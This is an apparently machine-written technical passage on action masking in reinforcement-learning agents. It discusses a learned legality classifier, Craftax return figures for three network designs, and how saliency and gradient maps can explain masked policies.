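The classifier adds one output for each action to the shared encoder. A sigmoid turns each output into an estimated probability that the action is legal, and the predicted mask marks the action as legal if the estimate is above 0.5. During training, the true mask restricts the agent's choices and provides the classifier's labels.

The classifier was 99% accurate, but marking every action as illegal would be at least 81% accurate, because only 12% to 19% of Craftax's actions are legal in a typical state. To make errors less harmful, the training loss gives more weight to mistakes that would change the policy most. With predicted masks, the weighted version scored 43.2, compared with 21.2 for a version without this weighting.

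The table gives average returns in Craftax for three network designs, each with four random seeds.

| Network | No mask | Mask only, true mask | Mask only, "predicted" mask | Mask and classifier, true mask | Mask and classifier, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |

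The score of −0.9 is hard to interpret. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the failure of agents trained with masking alone to their lack of a classifier, but don't explain how they produced a predicted mask for these agents. They may have removed the mask entirely, in which case the score would show that the policy depends on it. They may instead have used the output of an untrained classifier, which could have blocked useful actions that the policy would otherwise have chosen.

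All three designs scored −0.9, which suggests that the agents achieved almost nothing, and either explanation could produce that result. Agents don't always fail this badly without their mask. On the smallest μRTS map, Huang and Ontañón's agents earned an average return of 40 with their mask and still earned 33.5 without it.

When the classifier predicted the masks, all three designs performed about as well as agents trained without a mask, or slightly better. The classifier's benefit is less certain with true masks. In the abstract of their conference paper, Zabounidis and colleagues say that the classifier improves on masking alone, but in Craftax only the transformer hybrid had a higher average return. The recurrent network's return was nearly unchanged and the feedforward network's was lower, with a spread of 3.2 between seeds.

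### When a faint response is a true finding

A saliency map of a masked agent may be correct even if it shows little response to a feature that determines which actions are legal. The environment already applies the rule, so the network may not need that feature to choose among legal actions. The feature's role in the rules is therefore not enough to show that the saliency method failed.

A simple way to test whether the policy relies on a feature is to change the feature without changing which actions are legal. For example, a researcher could vary the worker's bank balance from 0 to 90 minerals, a range in which build stays illegal, and record the masked probabilities. If the probabilities hardly change across many states, the worker's choices among harvest, move and attack don't depend much on the balance in that range. The balance could still matter once the worker can afford a building.

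An agent that ignores legality features may work well with a reliable mask but fail if the mask is missing or wrong. Testing the agent without its mask, or with errors deliberately added to the mask, would measure that risk more directly than a saliency map.

### A gradient map of predicted legality

The gradient of a validity classifier shows which features affect its estimate of whether an action is legal. The real rule is a step function with no useful gradient, but the classifier approximates it with a smooth function. Suppose the worker's classifier gives build a raw score of 10(b − 1), where b is the bank balance in hundreds. At 90 minerals, the score is −1 and the estimated probability that build is legal is 0.27. The gradient of the score is (0, 0, 10), so the map correctly shows that only the bank balance affects whether build is legal.

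The classifier's raw score is usually a better output to explain than its probability v. The gradient of v is v(1 − v) times the gradient of the score, so it nearly vanishes when the classifier is certain. The score is the log-odds that one action is legal, so it has a fixed meaning on its own, unlike the logits of a softmax policy, which can all shift by the same constant without changing the policy.

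This example's curve is the smoothed threshold from the earlier section with a width T of 0.1, except that training, rather than the designer, sets the slope. More training can make the curve steeper without changing which states it classifies as legal. The relative sizes of the gradient's entries are therefore more informative than their absolute values.

A saliency map of the classifier shows what the classifier learned, which may differ from the actual rule. If workers in the training data usually had plenty of minerals nearby when they could afford a building, the classifier might rely on nearby minerals instead of the bank. The map could reveal this shortcut, and comparing the predicted mask with the true one would show where it causes errors. Zabounidis and colleagues recommend inspecting where the two masks disagree before using an agent without the true mask.

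When the agent uses the true mask, the classifier has no direct effect on its choice, and a written rule better explains why an action was forbidden. The classifier does decide which actions are available when the agent uses the predicted mask, so the classifier's saliency map then helps explain how the agent chooses actions. This could be useful for a robot trained in a simulator that knows which actions are legal but deployed without that information.

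Training a legality classifier alongside the policy also changes the policy, because the two share an encoder. The classifier's saliency map therefore can't explain an older agent that was trained without the classifier. Training a classifier on the older agent's frozen encoder leaves that agent unchanged, but the resulting map shows how legality can be predicted from the encoder's features, not whether the agent's policy uses those features.
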